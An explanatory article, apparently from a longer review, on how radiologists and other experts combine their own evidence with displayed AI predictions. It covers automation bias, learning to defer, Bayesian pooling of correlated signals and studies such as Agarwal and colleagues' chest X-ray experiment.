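# How experts combine their own judgment with displayed AI predictions

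## What is at issue when an expert sees a prediction before deciding?

AI decision support is the practice of showing a human expert a model's prediction about a case while leaving the decision to the expert. Radiologists work this way with software that reads scans, and judges with scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Economists and psychologists study how people revise their judgment after receiving such advice, and machine-learning researchers study how to build systems around those people. Both groups face the difficulty that an expert who has seen a prediction may decide differently than they would have alone. Accuracy figures from unaided experts may therefore not describe advised ones, yet much system design relies on those figures.

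Suppose a radiologist opens a chest X-ray and the screen shows "pneumonia: 80%" next to the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) put 227 professional radiologists in roughly this position. Their notation separates four things. The truth, ω, is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not. The private signal, s<sup>H</sup>, is everything the radiologist knows about the case apart from the software's output. The prediction, s<sup>A</sup>, is the displayed 80%. The decision, a, is what the radiologist then chooses to do, such as whether to recommend follow-up.

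Any advantage the radiologist has over the software comes from the private signal. A cloudy patch on the film might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough in the patient's notes suggests pus from pneumonia, while the absence of a cough makes blood, and therefore cancer, more likely. CheXpert, the neural network whose probabilities Agarwal and colleagues displayed, uses only the image, so its prediction cannot take the cough into account. But the radiologist looks at the same image, so the prediction partly repeats information the radiologist already has.

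The true state, ω, is itself an estimate. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues averaged the probabilities given by five experienced chest specialists and set ω to 1 when the average passed 50%. A "correct" answer in their study is therefore one that agrees with that panel.

### Beliefs, odds and decisions

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 80% gives odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and log-odds of about 1.39. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, and 20% gives about −1.39. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it, which is not true of probabilities.

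The displayed 80% justifies odds of 4 to 1 only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% really have the condition. A model can be very good at ranking sick patients above healthy ones and still give probabilities that are too high or too low. In *Who Goes First?*, a study of veterinary radiologists, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) warned participants in lay terms that the AI's confidence might not match real frequencies. Their tool flagged a finding as present only at 60% or above.

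A prediction can change an expert's belief without changing the decision, which also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A false positive is a call of "present" when the condition is absent, a false negative is a call of "absent" when it is present, and the two are rarely equally harmful. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the radiologist acts when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. If missing a pneumonia is four times as bad as a needless follow-up, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. A prediction that raises the radiologist's estimate from 40% to 70% then changes nothing for the patient, while one that raises it from 15% to 25% does.

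Most changes in an expert's belief don't show up in a yes-or-no decision, so researchers need to record both to see how much beliefs moved and which changes had consequences. Agarwal and colleagues collected both, using a probability slider and a follow-up recommendation, and so did Fogliato and colleagues.

### How the prediction reaches the expert

The simplest arrangement shows the prediction with the case. The main alternative withholds it until the expert has committed to a first judgment. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. In the one-step workflow, the prediction appeared with the image. In the two-step workflow, participants entered a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the prediction, and could then revise their diagnosis.

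The two-step group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right, and rarely changed a provisional diagnosis when the AI disagreed with it. Making a provisional diagnosis first seems to reduce the influence of both good and bad advice. The sample was only nineteen people, and the researchers deliberately picked many images on which radiologists disagree, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary work.

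Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, ran a similar comparison with 70 doctors and a diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those who used only conventional resources scored 75%. The trial was too small to determine whether the difference between 85% and 82% was due to chance.

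The study did find a complication that image classifiers don't have. In the second-opinion workflow, the doctor's own answers went into the chat before the AI produced its analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent output 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Such a second opinion partly repeats the doctor's own, so an expert who treats it as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

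Designers can also withhold predictions on some cases, typically those where the model's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that withholding reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but false negatives went up. One plausible reason is that experts take a missing prediction as a sign that there is nothing to find.

Finally, the expert may never see a prediction, because the system assigns the whole case to either the AI or the expert. In a 2025 editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed "case allocation" for radiology, in which AI alone manages some cases, a radiologist manages others, and the two together handle the rest. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a news report from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the example of a screening system that clears normal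 scans and sends only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

### Learning to defer

A model that hands some cases to an expert needs a rule for choosing them. An old approach, rejection learning, lets the model keep the cases it is confident about and pass on the rest. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who receives those cases. Their example is a melanoma detector that does badly on non-pigmented melanomas. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty.

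Their alternative, which they named learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system. When the model predicts, the loss is the model's error. When it outputs PASS, the decision-maker decides alone, perhaps with information that the model lacks, and the loss is that person's error on that case. Rejection learning assigns the same penalty to every PASS, and Madras and colleagues proved that it is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker's loss is constant across cases.

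The decision-makers were simulated. One test used records of criminal defendants, with 30% of the decision-maker's outputs for younger defendants flipped. The deferring model learned to pass fewer of the younger defendants' cases to the decision-maker, and more of the older defendants', than a rejecting model did.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formulated the problem in what is now the standard way. Each training example (x, y, m) consists of a case, its true label, and the expert's decision. The system learns a classifier that predicts the label and a deferral rule, called a rejector, that sends each case to the classifier or to the expert.

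Write *q* for the probability that the model's prediction is correct on a given kind of case, and *u* for the probability that the unaided expert is. The rule that minimises the system's errors is then very short:

defer when *u* ≥ *q*

Either the expert or the model alone decides each case, so the best policy is to choose whichever is less likely to be wrong on that case. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of case. On the first, the model is right 95% of the time and the expert 85%. On the second, the model is right 70% of the time and the expert 80%. Either one alone would be right 82.5% of the time overall. Assigning the first kind to the model and the second to the expert raises this to 87.5%.

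In practice *u* and *q* are unknown, and a raw count of errors is hard to minimise directly. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is a network with one extra output. If there are K possible labels, the network spreads its probability over K + 1 options, the additional one being "defer", and the loss on each triple is

−log p(y) − [m = y] · log p(defer)

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. So the true label always earns credit, and deferral earns credit only where the expert got the case right. Averaged over many cases of the same kind, the weights on the label terms are the true label probabilities, which sum to 1, and the weight on the deferral term is *u*. The loss is then lowest when each label gets its true probability divided by 1 + *u*, and "defer" gets *u* divided by 1 + *u*. The most probable label has true probability *q*, since the ideal classifier picks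 it. "Defer" therefore matches or beats every label exactly when *u* ≥ *q*, which is the ideal rule.

In Mozannar and Sontag's formulation, the expert's decision *m* depends on the case, its true label and whatever else the expert knows. It does not depend on the classifier's output, because the deferral rule acts first and the expert then decides without seeing any prediction. The triples therefore contain only decisions made without advice, which is a weakness here because this section concerns experts who see a prediction before deciding.

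Later work has mostly kept this feature. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) drops the assumption that an expert is equally reliable all day and lets the deferral rule adjust as a radiologist tires. The expert's chance of being right varies with the case and the time, but not with what the screen shows. That is the right quantity to estimate if the expert decides deferred cases without seeing the prediction. If the screen also shows the prediction on those cases, the rule compares *q* with the wrong number, because seeing the prediction may change the expert's chance of being right.

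### Advised accuracy and switches

The number it needs is *w*, the probability that the expert decides correctly when the prediction is on display. The gap between *w* and *u* comes from changes of decision that the advice causes. A helpful switch goes from wrong to right, a harmful switch from right to wrong, and

*w* = *u* + (rate of helpful switches) − (rate of harmful switches)

with both rates taken over all cases of the kind in question. Say an expert working alone gets 80 cases in 100 right. If advice rescues 9 of the other 20 and spoils 4 of the 80, *w* is 85%. Advice that rescues 5 and spoils none gives 85% as well, though a hospital might feel quite differently about the two. The trial by Everett and colleagues shows such a mixture, in scores rather than right-or-wrong calls. Among doctors who got the AI's opinion second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases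 and fell in 12 after they consulted it. In 83 cases the scores stayed put.

An expert and a model do not have a single *w*, because it depends on the particular prediction and how it is displayed. Radiologists in the two-step workflow of Fogliato and colleagues followed the AI less than those in the one-step workflow. It is also hard to break *w* down into individual switches, because a one-step workflow does not record what the expert would have decided alone. Switches can then be observed only if the expert reads the same case twice. Agarwal and colleagues had some of their radiologists do this, with at least two weeks between readings so that memory of the case could fade.

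### Two meanings of "automation bias"

The literature calls this kind of problem automation bias, but definitions of the term differ. The original comes from research on automated aids in settings such as aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces omission errors, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, when they follow a wrong recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it more loosely as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information.

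Quantitative studies usually count behaviour. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted the cases in which wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgment, and found a rate of about 7%. These cases are harmful switches, though the paper uses a different term. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares West Point cadets with the general public, codes any switch to incorrect advice as automation bias.

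Agarwal and colleagues, who are economists, define automation bias by how someone reasons, whereas the pathologists' 7% describes what happened. The economists' model puts one weight on the AI's evidence and another on the expert's own, both on the log-odds scale. Automation bias means giving the AI's evidence more weight than one's own, and automation neglect means giving it less.

An expert can weigh a prediction correctly and still make a harmful switch. For example, a radiologist might put pneumonia at 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, from the private signal alone. If the model then supplies independent evidence that favours "no pneumonia" by 9 to 1, correct updating gives odds of 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. That is below the 20% threshold from earlier, so the radiologist drops the follow-up. If the patient did have pneumonia, this is a harmful switch, even though the radiologist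 weighed the evidence correctly. Conversely, an expert who gives the model far too much weight will make hardly any harmful switches if the model is hardly ever wrong.

From here on, *automation bias* means, in the behavioural sense, following incorrect displayed advice when one would have decided correctly without it. Mistakes in the weights are called *over-weighting* and *under-weighting*, even where the economists call them automation bias and automation neglect.

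## How should a rational expert combine a prediction with their own evidence?

Judging whether an expert gave a prediction too much weight requires knowing how much weight it deserved. An expert can work this out with Bayes' rule if they know how often the model errs, how often they err themselves, and how correlated the two sets of errors are. Few experts know all of this, so the rule serves better as a benchmark than as a description of what experts do.

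Take the radiologist with a private signal s<sup>H</sup> and a displayed prediction s<sup>A</sup>, and let ω = 1 mean that the patient has pneumonia. After seeing both, the log-odds of pneumonia should be the sum of three terms:

log-odds(ω = 1)
+ log [ P(s<sup>H</sup> given ω = 1) / P(s<sup>H</sup> given ω = 0) ]
+ log [ P(s<sup>A</sup> given ω = 1 and s<sup>H</sup>) / P(s<sup>A</sup> given ω = 0 and s<sup>H</sup>) ]

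The first term is the base rate, or how common pneumonia is among such patients before anyone looks at the film. Each bracket holds a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence appears in patients with pneumonia than in patients without it.

The last bracket is conditional on s<sup>H</sup>. It is how much more often the model shows 80% for sick patients than for healthy ones, among patients who *already look like this one to the radiologist*. A validation study of the software normally measures the ratio over all patients. The two ratios are equal if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, the radiologist's impression doesn't help predict what the model will show. That would be surprising, because both signals come from the same X-ray.

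Calibrated probabilities already include the base rate, so an expert combining two of them should also take care to count it only once. Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist's own estimate is 40% (2 to 3), and the model's displayed prediction is 80% (4 to 1). The model's odds are 36 times the base-rate odds, so its evidence is worth a factor of 36. If that evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the combined odds are 2/3 × 36, or 24 to 1, which is a probability of 96%, whereas most people would probably instinctively choose a number between 40% and 80%.

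### What a second flag is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example with a rare disease that affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the sick patients and 1% of the healthy ones, so a flag from either has a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the odds of disease from 1 to 999 to 70 to 999, a probability of only 6.5%. A second, independent flag multiplies the odds by 70 again, to 4,900 to 999, which raises the probability to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, it is justified only when both the doctor and the AI flag the patient.

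Now suppose the AI reads the same evidence as the doctor, in the same way. Whenever the doctor flags a patient, the AI does too, whether or not the patient is sick. The AI's flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 6.5%.

If the AI copies even a small share of the doctor's calls, their agreement loses most of its value in this example, because false alarms are rare and the copied ones soon outnumber the independent ones. Suppose the AI reproduces the doctor's call in one case out of ten and judges independently in the other nine. Each still has the same 70% and 1% rates overall. But among healthy patients whom the doctor has flagged, the AI now flags 10.9% instead of 1%, while among sick ones the rate rises only from 70% to 73%. The second flag has a likelihood ratio of about 6.7, and the probability after two flags is 32%. If the AI reproduces the doctor's call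 half the time, the probability is under 11%.

A prediction can also be more valuable to someone who has the expert's information than to someone who has only the prediction. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of the first value to the second can be any number from zero upwards. Their construction for very large ratios is roughly like this example. A faulty scanner flips half its images left to right, and only the technician knows which ones. A model that reads which lung is affected is then right half the time, no better than guessing. The technician's list of flipped images contains no information about the lungs, but combining it with the model's predictions locates the disease almost as well as an unflipped scan would.

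### Treating an opinion as data

Decision analysts worked on this problem decades before experts could consult neural networks. Morris (1974), in *Decision Analysis Expert Use*, set out what he called the first theory of using experts that is fully consistent with the Bayesian view of probability. The decision-maker writes down what they know about the expert, treats the expert's opinion as evidence, and updates on it. In the sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that a decision-maker with a single calibrated expert should multiply the expert's probabilities by their own and rescale the results to sum to 1. The same multiplication works in the pneumonia example once one divides the base rate out of the model's odds.

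Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed what was already a large literature on it. The simplest method is a weighted average, which is never more extreme than the most extreme opinion in it. The average of two 6.5% opinions is therefore 6.5%, even if the opinions are independent. Multiplying the opinions treats each one as new evidence, so the result can be too extreme when they share evidence.

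Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, built a model that allows for dependence, and found the combined distribution quite sensitive to how strong the dependence is. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that the value of consulting further sources can fall off rapidly. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, expressed the loss as a head count: *m* dependent experts are worth *k* independent ones, where *k* is at most *m*. For equally precise numerical estimates whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the variance of their average gives

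*k* = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of experts is worth more than two.

*Combining Overlapping Information* covers experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information, as when a radiologist and a program look at the same film.

### Why an ideal reasoner is never worse off, on average

If an expert correctly combines a prediction with their own evidence, seeing the prediction can't lower the expected quality of their decision. This result is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a note on it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces related arguments to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish logician, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

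The proof compares choosing with and without the information. Without it, the decision-maker picks the single act that does best on average across all the results the information might have shown. With it, they can pick the best act for each result. They could still pick the same act every time, so having the information can't make them do worse on average, and they do better if the best act differs between results.

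Suppose a missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 4 and a needless follow-up as a loss of 1. A radiologist who thinks pneumonia is 40% likely orders the follow-up, with an expected loss of 0.6. Now suppose an AI prediction will move the radiologist's estimate to 70% or 10%, with equal chances. The radiologist will order the follow-up at 70% (expected loss 0.3) and skip it at 10% (expected loss 0.4), so the average falls to 0.35. If the prediction could only move the estimate to 50% or 30%, the radiologist would order the follow-up either way and the average would stay at 0.6.

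This is a claim about averages, so even an ideal reasoner still makes some harmful switches.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. Information must be free, and gathering it must not change what is being observed. The decision-maker must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. As a counterexample, Skyrms describes a prisoner who would be right to refuse information because they expect a captor to implant a worm that will make the prisoner update on the *opposite* of whatever they observe.

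An expert who misunderstands the AI's evidence is in a similar position but doesn't know it. They expect the prediction to help because they assume they'll interpret it correctly. A hospital therefore can't rely on the theorem to guarantee that predictions will help real radiologists. But the theorem does imply that if advice that takes no time or effort to read makes decisions worse on average, the cause is how people use it.

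### Marginal value minus a penalty

Amin and colleagues turn this into an identity. Write the improvement from AI assistance as the expected loss of the expert alone minus the expected loss of the advised expert. Then

improvement = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value of a prediction is how much an ideal reasoner with the expert's evidence would gain from it. This value is never negative. The penalty is the average distance between the ideal answer and the expert's actual answer. The prediction does harm exactly when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

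Amin and colleagues prove this for squared error, log loss and the other Bregman losses, for which "distance" has a precise meaning. When a decision is either right or wrong, the penalty can still be calculated by subtraction, but it is no longer a distance between beliefs, because many wrong beliefs lead to the right decision.

To work out when the penalty dominates, they model the evidence as a large pool of equally informative clues about an unknown quantity *Y*, such as the size of a tumour. Each clue equals *Y* plus independent, normally distributed noise. The expert sees some of the clues and averages them, and the AI does the same with its own selection. The strength of each average is its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance and grows in proportion to the number of clues. The expert's precision is τ<sub>H</sub>, the AI's is τ<sub>A</sub>, and that of the background knowledge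 everyone starts with is τ<sub>0</sub>.

The information overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has. If the AI draws on six clues and the expert has four of them, λ is 0.67. The measure is deliberately one-sided. It doesn't count how many of the *expert's* clues the AI has, which will matter later.

Given the overlap, one can split the AI's average into a part that repeats the expert's and a part that is new:

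A = λH + (1 − λ)Ã

Here H is the expert's average, A is the AI's, and Ã is new information whose errors are independent of the expert's. Its precision is

τ̃ = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ<sub>A</sub> − λ²/τ<sub>H</sub>)

An ideal reasoner extracts Ã and ends with an expected squared error of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ̃). Without the AI prediction, the expert's expected squared error is 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>). The difference is the prediction's marginal value, which grows with the AI's precision and shrinks with overlap and with the expert's own skill.

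This ideal falls slightly short of the best possible. Suppose the expert and the AI have six clues each, four of them shared, and that six clues give a precision of 1. The AI's two new clues should then add 0.33, but the formula adds only 0.20, because the expert in the model keeps an overall impression rather than the individual clues and so can't subtract the shared ones exactly. A radiologist who knew which features of the film the software had picked up could do better than the model's perfect reasoner.

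### The cost of ignoring overlap

Now suppose the expert knows how precise each source is but treats the two as independent. This mistake is called signal dependence neglect, or more commonly correlation neglect when the signals are numerical and correlated, as they are here. Amin and colleagues chose it because experiments have found it in several settings, including among the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues.

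Such an expert takes a weighted average of the starting estimate, their own evidence and the AI's, with weights in proportion to τ<sub>0</sub>, τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub>. Let T be the sum of the three. If the errors really were independent, the expected squared error would be 1/T. But the expert's error and the AI's have a covariance of λ/τ<sub>H</sub>, because they come partly from the same clues. The variance of a sum includes twice each covariance times the two weights, here 2 × (τ<sub>H</sub>/T) × (τ<sub>A</sub>/T) × (λ/τ<sub>H</sub>). The τ<sub>H</sub> cancels, which leaves

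expected loss = 1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T²

Consider a very weak AI. Adding it lowers the first term at a rate of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)² per unit of precision, and the second term rises at 2λ times that rate. If λ is below one half, the advice helps from the start, and it goes on helping at any strength. If λ is above one half, weak advice hurts, and it starts to help only when

τ<sub>A</sub> > (τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)(2λ − 1)

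The AI on its own has a loss of 1/(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>). Setting that against the advised expert's loss gives a second threshold, above which the AI does better without the expert:

τ<sub>A</sub> > [τ<sub>H</sub> − 2λτ<sub>0</sub> + √((τ<sub>H</sub> − 2λτ<sub>0</sub>)² + 8λτ<sub>H</sub>(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>))] / 4λ

Between the two, the advised expert does better than both the expert alone and the AI alone, which is called complementarity. This range disappears when the overlap λ reaches ½ + τ<sub>H</sub>/(2(τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub>)). Above that value, an expert who ignores the overlap should never see the prediction, and whichever of the expert and the AI does better alone should make the decision.

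These numbers use τ<sub>0</sub> = τ<sub>H</sub> = 1 and λ = 0.67. Each entry is an expected squared error, so lower is better. Advice starts to help when the AI's precision reaches 0.68, and the AI does better alone once its precision reaches about 1.10.

| AI precision | Expert alone | AI alone | Advised expert, ideal weights | Advised expert, ignoring overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.491 | 0.511 |
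| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.482 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.415 | 0.456 |

In the first row, the AI's information could lower the expert's expected error by 0.009, but misusing it adds 0.020, so the expert would do better without seeing the prediction. An expert who assumes independence wouldn't notice, because they believe their expected error has fallen from 0.500 to 1/T, or 0.435, when it has risen to 0.511. I expect they would say in a survey that the tool was helpful.

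In the second row, the AI is as good as the expert, and even the naive combination beats both. In the third row, the AI is better than the expert, but the naive expert loses nearly half of that advantage. In the ideal column, a perfect reasoner improves on the AI by only 0.002, so better training of experts could add little beyond the AI alone.

### Is automation inevitable?

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is ultimately unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This conclusion depends heavily on the second condition. In their model, an ideal reasoner is never worse than the AI alone, so, as they acknowledge, anything that teaches experts to discount shared evidence raises the threshold for automation.

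The first condition also has an upper limit, because the AI's precision can't grow indefinitely while overlap stays fixed. The AI can't share more clues with the expert than the expert has, so λτ<sub>A</sub> can't exceed τ<sub>H</sub>. This constraint, which the paper itself imposes, caps the AI's precision at τ<sub>H</sub>/λ. In the worked example the cap is 1.49, so the range in which the AI does better alone runs from 1.10 to 1.49. The paper's summary of the regimes wrongly extends that range to infinity. At the cap, the AI has every clue the expert has, so the expert would be redundant even if they reasoned perfectly.

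An AI may never reach the automation threshold. To justify holding λ fixed, Amin and colleagues divide the clues into those an AI could in principle access and those it couldn't, such as some things a doctor notices at the bedside. A better model draws more clues at random from the accessible pool, so the proportions of shared and new clues stay steady. But the pool is finite, and if the AI can access only a fraction *s* of the expert's clues, its precision can't exceed *s* times τ<sub>H</sub>/λ. In the worked example, it can then reach the threshold only if *s* is above about 0.74. If the AI can't access 30% of the expert's clues, the best possible AI has a precision of about 1.04 and a loss of 0.489, while the expert who uses it naively has a loss of 0.479. In that case it is better to keep the expert however much the AI improves, even though the expert reasons badly.

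I read the result as depending on what information the AI can access. If nearly everything the expert knows is in the file, the model predicts that a good enough AI should take over from an expert who double-counts. It may never be right for the AI to take over if the expert examines the patient and the AI doesn't. New sensors or a habit of typing bedside observations into the chart would change the answer by giving the AI more information, and Amin and colleagues note that λ would shift as well.

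The random draw is also a strong assumption, because developers don't choose at random what a model learns. A model trained to imitate doctors' reports will presumably pick up what doctors already see. Workflow can also increase the overlap without any change in the model. When the GPT-4 assistant tested by Everett and colleagues received the doctor's diagnoses before giving its own, it often repeated them. Amin and colleagues suggest reducing the overlap by training AI systems to predict the part of the truth that experts miss.

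### Leaving the combination to an algorithm

If people are poor at allowing for overlap, a program could do it for them. The expert judges the case without seeing the model's prediction, and a statistical rule then combines the two. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 145 people and five image classifiers. Both the people and the classifiers sorted photographs of everyday objects and animals, distorted with four levels of noise, into 16 categories. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

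The merging model estimates the correlation between two sources' hidden scores for each label, given the true label. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. When both members of a pair are equally good, the paper's formula reduces to the earlier count of independent judges. By that count, a person and a machine are equivalent to 2/1.4, or 1.43, independent judges, while two people are equivalent to only 2/1.7, or 1.18. Adding a machine that is somewhat worse than a person can therefore help more than adding a second person.

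In the paper, a mixed pair beat both kinds of unmixed pair only if the person and the machine performed at similar levels, and including AlexNet, the weakest classifier, didn't always help. The paper defines complementarity by comparing pairs with pairs, so it doesn't test whether an advised expert does better than the expert or the AI alone. Lower correlation isn't always better. If one source is much weaker than the other, a high correlation can help, because the weak source then reveals some of the strong one's noise.

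The mixed pairs were more accurate when their answers were combined using confidence ratings from both sides and a correction for each side's typical mistakes. They got 93.3% right at the lowest noise level and 74.8% at the highest, compared with 89.5% and 63.6% using labels alone and no correction.

To estimate a correlation, the program needs cases on which it has the person's answer, the machine's answer and the truth. Less demanding methods don't need all three for the same cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes one by Kerrigan and colleagues that learns the classifier from one dataset and the person's error rates from another, which need not contain the same cases. The method assumes that the person's predictions are independent of the classifier's, which builds correlation neglect into the software. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*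 (2026) points out that the theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues treats the model's parameters as known. In practice someone has to estimate them, and the uncertainty may make complementarity harder to reach.

### Why calibration is not enough

Even when both parties are calibrated, yes-or-no decisions still require this data, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider any fixed rule that takes two or more calibrated probabilities and returns a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it never does worse than the *least* accurate party, whatever the mix of cases. Although this is a low bar, the only rules that meet it are those that essentially always follow the same party, except that they may switch when another party is completely certain, at exactly 0% or 100%.

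A small example, built with the method of their proof, shows what goes wrong. Picture 32 patients:

- 3 are healthy. The doctor puts them at 90% likely to be sick and the model puts them at 40%.
- 27 are sick. The doctor says 90% and the model says 100%.
- 2 are sick. The doctor says 100% and the model says 40%.

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. Of the 30 patients the doctor puts at 90%, 27 are sick, and of the 5 the model puts at 40%, 2 are sick. For another 32 patients, the roles of doctor and model are exchanged. Over all 64 patients, the doctor and the model would each make 5 mistakes alone. Averaging their probabilities gives 65% for each of the 6 healthy patients, so this method calls them all sick and makes 6 mistakes. Going with whichever of the two is more confident makes the same 6 mistakes.

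Yet anyone who knew that a 90% paired with a 40% occurs only in healthy people could get all 64 of these patients right. You can't see this from either party's calibration, because calibration describes each party's probabilities separately. Once you know that the model gave 40%, a doctor's 90% no longer means a 90% chance of disease. The conditional likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule accounts for this dependence.

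Peng and colleagues find that the methods that do work rely on one of two conditions. Either the parties' errors are independent, as in Condorcet's theorem that a majority of independent jurors is more accurate than a single juror, or someone has learned from data how the parties' predictions relate to the truth. An expert looking at a probability on a screen can't count on either condition.

The theorem shows that calibrated probabilities alone can't guarantee complementarity, but it doesn't rule complementarity out. It applies when performance is measured by counting right and wrong calls, but under squared error a plain average of the probabilities is never worse than the worse party. Peng and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to decisions with more than two options. Their rules also use only the probabilities, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with the software can re-examine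 the film to look for the reason.

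## How do radiologists combine AI predictions with their own reading?

A prediction helps an ideal reasoner on average, but it can hurt someone who ignores how much it overlaps with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether real radiologists behave more like the first or the second. They first circulated the paper in 2023 and last revised it in August 2026.

In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system. They saw CheXpert's probabilities in a random half of the readings and, separately, the patient's clinical history in a random half. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the history, or with both. Some notes were much more useful than others. One was just the word "Trauma",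 while another listed vomiting and chest discomfort and named the conditions that worried the doctor.

Before starting, participants read about how the AI worked and how accurate it had been, looked at its output for 50 example X-rays, and had to pass a quiz. One question checked that they knew the AI ignores the clinical history. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so most participants had not dismissed the tool when they produced the results below.

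Radiologists differ in skill and are expensive to hire, which makes it costly to compare one group with another. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had each person work in several conditions, in three different arrangements:

- **Separate patients.** 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- **Repeated readings.** 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
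- **AI second.** 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then the same 50 with it.

Researchers can measure the average effect of AI predictions by having radiologists read different patients with and without them, but to see how a radiologist's judgment of one case changes, they need repeated readings of that case. Comparing readings from separate sessions works only if radiologists forget the predictions they saw earlier. They seem to have done so, because their judgments moved towards predictions shown in the current session but not towards those from a previous session. The AI-second arrangement, in which radiologists read each case before seeing the prediction, doesn't rely on forgetting, but a change in judgment might come simply from looking at the film again.

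The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (something other than air fills part of the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (the heart or the centre of the chest looks wrong). The study treats the average opinion of five chest specialists, who saw both the X-ray and the history, as the correct answer.

### How much the AI could have added

Agarwal and colleagues scored the AI and each radiologist by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so someone who overstates every probability can still have an AUC of 1.

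The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate reached 0.88, higher than that of 86% of the radiologists. The radiologists' estimates therefore added useful information, even though most radiologists would have agreed with the panel more often by copying the AI.

Radiologists' unaided readings contain information the AI lacks, but they also overlap with its predictions. Among patients to whom the AI gave similar probabilities, radiologists who hadn't seen those probabilities still gave higher ones to the patients the panel judged sick. But among patients with the same true condition, radiologists' probabilities also rose with the AI's, so the two signals are not conditionally independent.

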